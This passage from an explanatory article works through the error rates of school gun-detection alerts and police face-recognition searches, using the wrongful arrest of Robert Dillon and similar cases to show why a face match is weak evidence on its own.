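Reviewers can remove most false alerts before anyone calls the police. Suppose two reviewers check each alert in the illustration, one after the other. Each rejects 96% of the false alerts that reach them and recognises 95% of the real guns.

| Stage | False alerts a year | Real guns a year | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 7,000 | 1.80 | 0.03% |
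| After the first reviewer | 280 | 1.71 | 0.6% |
| After the second reviewer | 11 | 1.62 | 13% |

Two reviews make a call to the police several hundred times as likely to be justified, but they miss about a tenth of the guns that the software found. About seven in eight of the remaining alerts are still false, so officers who respond to one should be prepared to find no gun.

The table is probably too optimistic because it treats the two reviewers' mistakes as unrelated. Both reviewers see the same image, and an image that fools the first is more likely than average to fool the second. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may also dismiss the next one too quickly. At Kenwood, the second review worked when the district's staff cancelled an alert that Omnilert's staff had passed.

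Review helps only if the people who can call the police act on its result. Suppose that each person who receives a cancelled alert has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and reporting a gun. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

With three recipients, it is about 3%. In practice, some recipients are much more likely to act than others, but the calculation shows why the inspector general questioned the number of people on the list.

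Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," said Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety there. He told The Banner that the system had produced no false positives in the district. He may not count alerts for toy guns, because he also described contacting the parents of students who had been playing with them. Baltimore County is also much larger, so the two records are hard to compare.

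The Lawyers' Committee recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. The call about Kenwood reached the first officer as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave the officer no reason to ask whether someone had cancelled an alert. The organisation argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a search, and that police should not detain students merely for standing near the person in the image.

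Better evidence may be hard to obtain. Maryland is evaluating weapon detection in its 24 school systems, with a final report due by 1 December 2026. But the information collected for the study is not a public record under a state law quoted in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), so outside researchers may see the state's conclusions but not the alerts they are based on.

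### Face searches in a large gallery

Gun detection errors add up because thousands of cameras run all year, while face search errors can add up within a single search because the software compares one face with millions of others. The software ranks the faces in its database by similarity, so someone comes first even when the culprit isn't in the database.

Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people. A search then produces about

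$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

false matches. If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds them, they are one of about 11 candidates. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all ten or so candidates are innocent. The chance that such a search produces no false match at all is about 1 in 22,000, assuming that the comparisons are independent.

The best algorithms can do much better than this on good photographs. The strict threshold in the 2021 NIST test described earlier allows about one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At that rate, about one in 1,200 searches of a 10-million-person gallery would produce a false match, and the best algorithms still found the great majority of the people who were in the gallery. A large gallery doesn't by itself make face search unreliable. But police lose the protection of a strict threshold if they ask for the most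 similar faces regardless of score.

Surveillance stills also show facial detail less clearly than good portraits. In a portrait, the person faces the camera in even light and the face fills much of the picture. A security camera usually films people from above and at a distance, often in poor light, while they are moving or turned away, and compression removes more detail. The details that distinguish the culprit from people who look similar are usually small, so they are among the first to disappear. The culprit's own photograph then scores lower against the still, and a stranger's may score higher.

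With a strict threshold, a search for a blurred face will often return nobody, which misses a match but harms no innocent person. Without a strict threshold, the search returns whoever looks most like the blurred face. Algorithms have probably improved since 2021, but they cannot recover details that the camera didn't record.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A Jacksonville Sheriff's Office employee ran grainy surveillance photographs of him through a face-search program, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match, according to *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition match* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida. Dillon, whom the ACLU represents, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

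The sheriff's office uses FACES, a system that the sheriff of Pinellas County operates with algorithms from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. A similarity score is not a probability, although news reports have also called this a "93% match", which suggests a 93% chance that the match was correct. In the earlier example, my colleague's mug scored 0.78, but that did not mean there was a 78% chance that it was mine. The chance that Dillon was the culprit depended on how many other people in the gallery would have scored about as high, and on whether the culprit was in the gallery at all.

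Police then added witness identifications to the face match. The ACLU of Florida mentions one restaurant employee who picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup. Police say two witnesses identified him, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. An officer of the Jacksonville Beach police, a different agency from the one that ran the search, swore the affidavit for the arrest warrant, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

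Evidence about location suggested that Dillon was not the culprit. A McDonald's employee had described the culprit as a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away and told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Police also searched records from automatic licence plate readers and found no sign of his car near the restaurant. The plate search is fairly weak evidence, since a car can avoid the readers and Dillon could have travelled in somebody else's, but a person is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant five hours from home. Police left all of this evidence out of the warrant application, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*.

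The police had the information to weigh place against appearance, as the lynx researchers did, but a judge who never saw it could not.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he has since had the record cleared. He sued on 10 June 2026, seeking damages and changes in police policy. None of these accounts suggests that police treated his clothing or build as confirmation. The witnesses may have considered his build, but the published accounts don't explain why they chose his photograph.

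### Other arrests

A second man has blamed the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office for a false face match. Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft that investigators later determined he did not commit, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*. Like Dillon, Richardson lived far from the crime.

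*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified only as "Nick", whom the sheriff's officers also wrongly pursued. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove one police report. "Nick" may not be the man's real name, and he could be Richardson, so it would be unsafe to count the two reports as separate cases.

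ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* lists arrests outside Jacksonville, including those of Beau Burgess, whom police in Orlando arrested in August 2025, and Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. The entry for Lipps gives the place and date but not what the software returned, what the Fargo police added to it, or whether they took her build, clothing or whereabouts as confirmation. It is therefore evidence that such arrests happen in several states, but it does not show what went wrong in Lipps's case.

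### Using a match as a lead

Police defend face search as a way to find leads, not as proof. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick" any officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. Vendors make a similar case. Omnilert stresses that people check its alerts, and Intel says in a brief on Veritone's Track that the tool supports human decisions.

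This argument has merit. A search that narrows 10 million people to 11, including the culprit, is useful even though the other ten are innocent. Detectives have always followed tips that turned out to be wrong. Police then need evidence that distinguishes the culprit from the other ten.

The ACLU of Florida's main objection is that a photo lineup often can't catch a false face match. The person falsely matched usually looks like the culprit, and the lineup puts their photograph among those of people chosen at random. A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well may therefore pick the lookalike.

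Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of the 11 candidates is equally likely to be the culprit, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 10. A witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 90% of the time and a lookalike 70% of the time. If the witness picks a candidate, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.13$$

and the chance that the candidate is the culprit rises only from 9% to 11%. A second witness with the same habits would raise it to 14%. By contrast, suppose police find that the candidate's car was outside the restaurant at the right time, which would be true of 90% of culprits but only 1% of lookalikes. The odds become

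$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} = 9$$

and the chance rises to 90%. The car is much better evidence because looking like the culprit doesn't make somebody's car more likely to be there. A similar build would add little for the same reason as the lineup, especially if the witness had already taken it into account. Clothing could add more if it were unusual and police found it in the candidate's home, but a common jacket would not.

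Waters's rule is therefore sound but incomplete, because an officer can follow it by adding a lineup and still have little more evidence than the face search provided. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), the complaint in Dillon's case accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also faults police for treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate independently.

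When the ACLU sued Detroit police in 2021 on behalf of Robert Williams, who later received a $300,000 settlement, supporters of face search described such arrests as isolated mistakes. The ACLU of Georgia replies that the wrongful arrests have continued. Its list of more than a dozen shows that the problem persists, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require the number of searches, how many led to arrests and how many of those arrests were wrongful. Police rarely publish these figures, and people who never learn that a face search led to their arrest will not appear on any list.

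Public records also seldom show which cue caused an error. In Dillon's case they include a score of 93% but not what made the two faces similar to the software, which could have been face shape, hair, angle or blur. To find out, an independent examiner would need the original still, the full candidate list with scores, and the version of the algorithm police used. The examiner could then change the hair, lighting or sharpness one at a time and see whether Dillon's rank changed.
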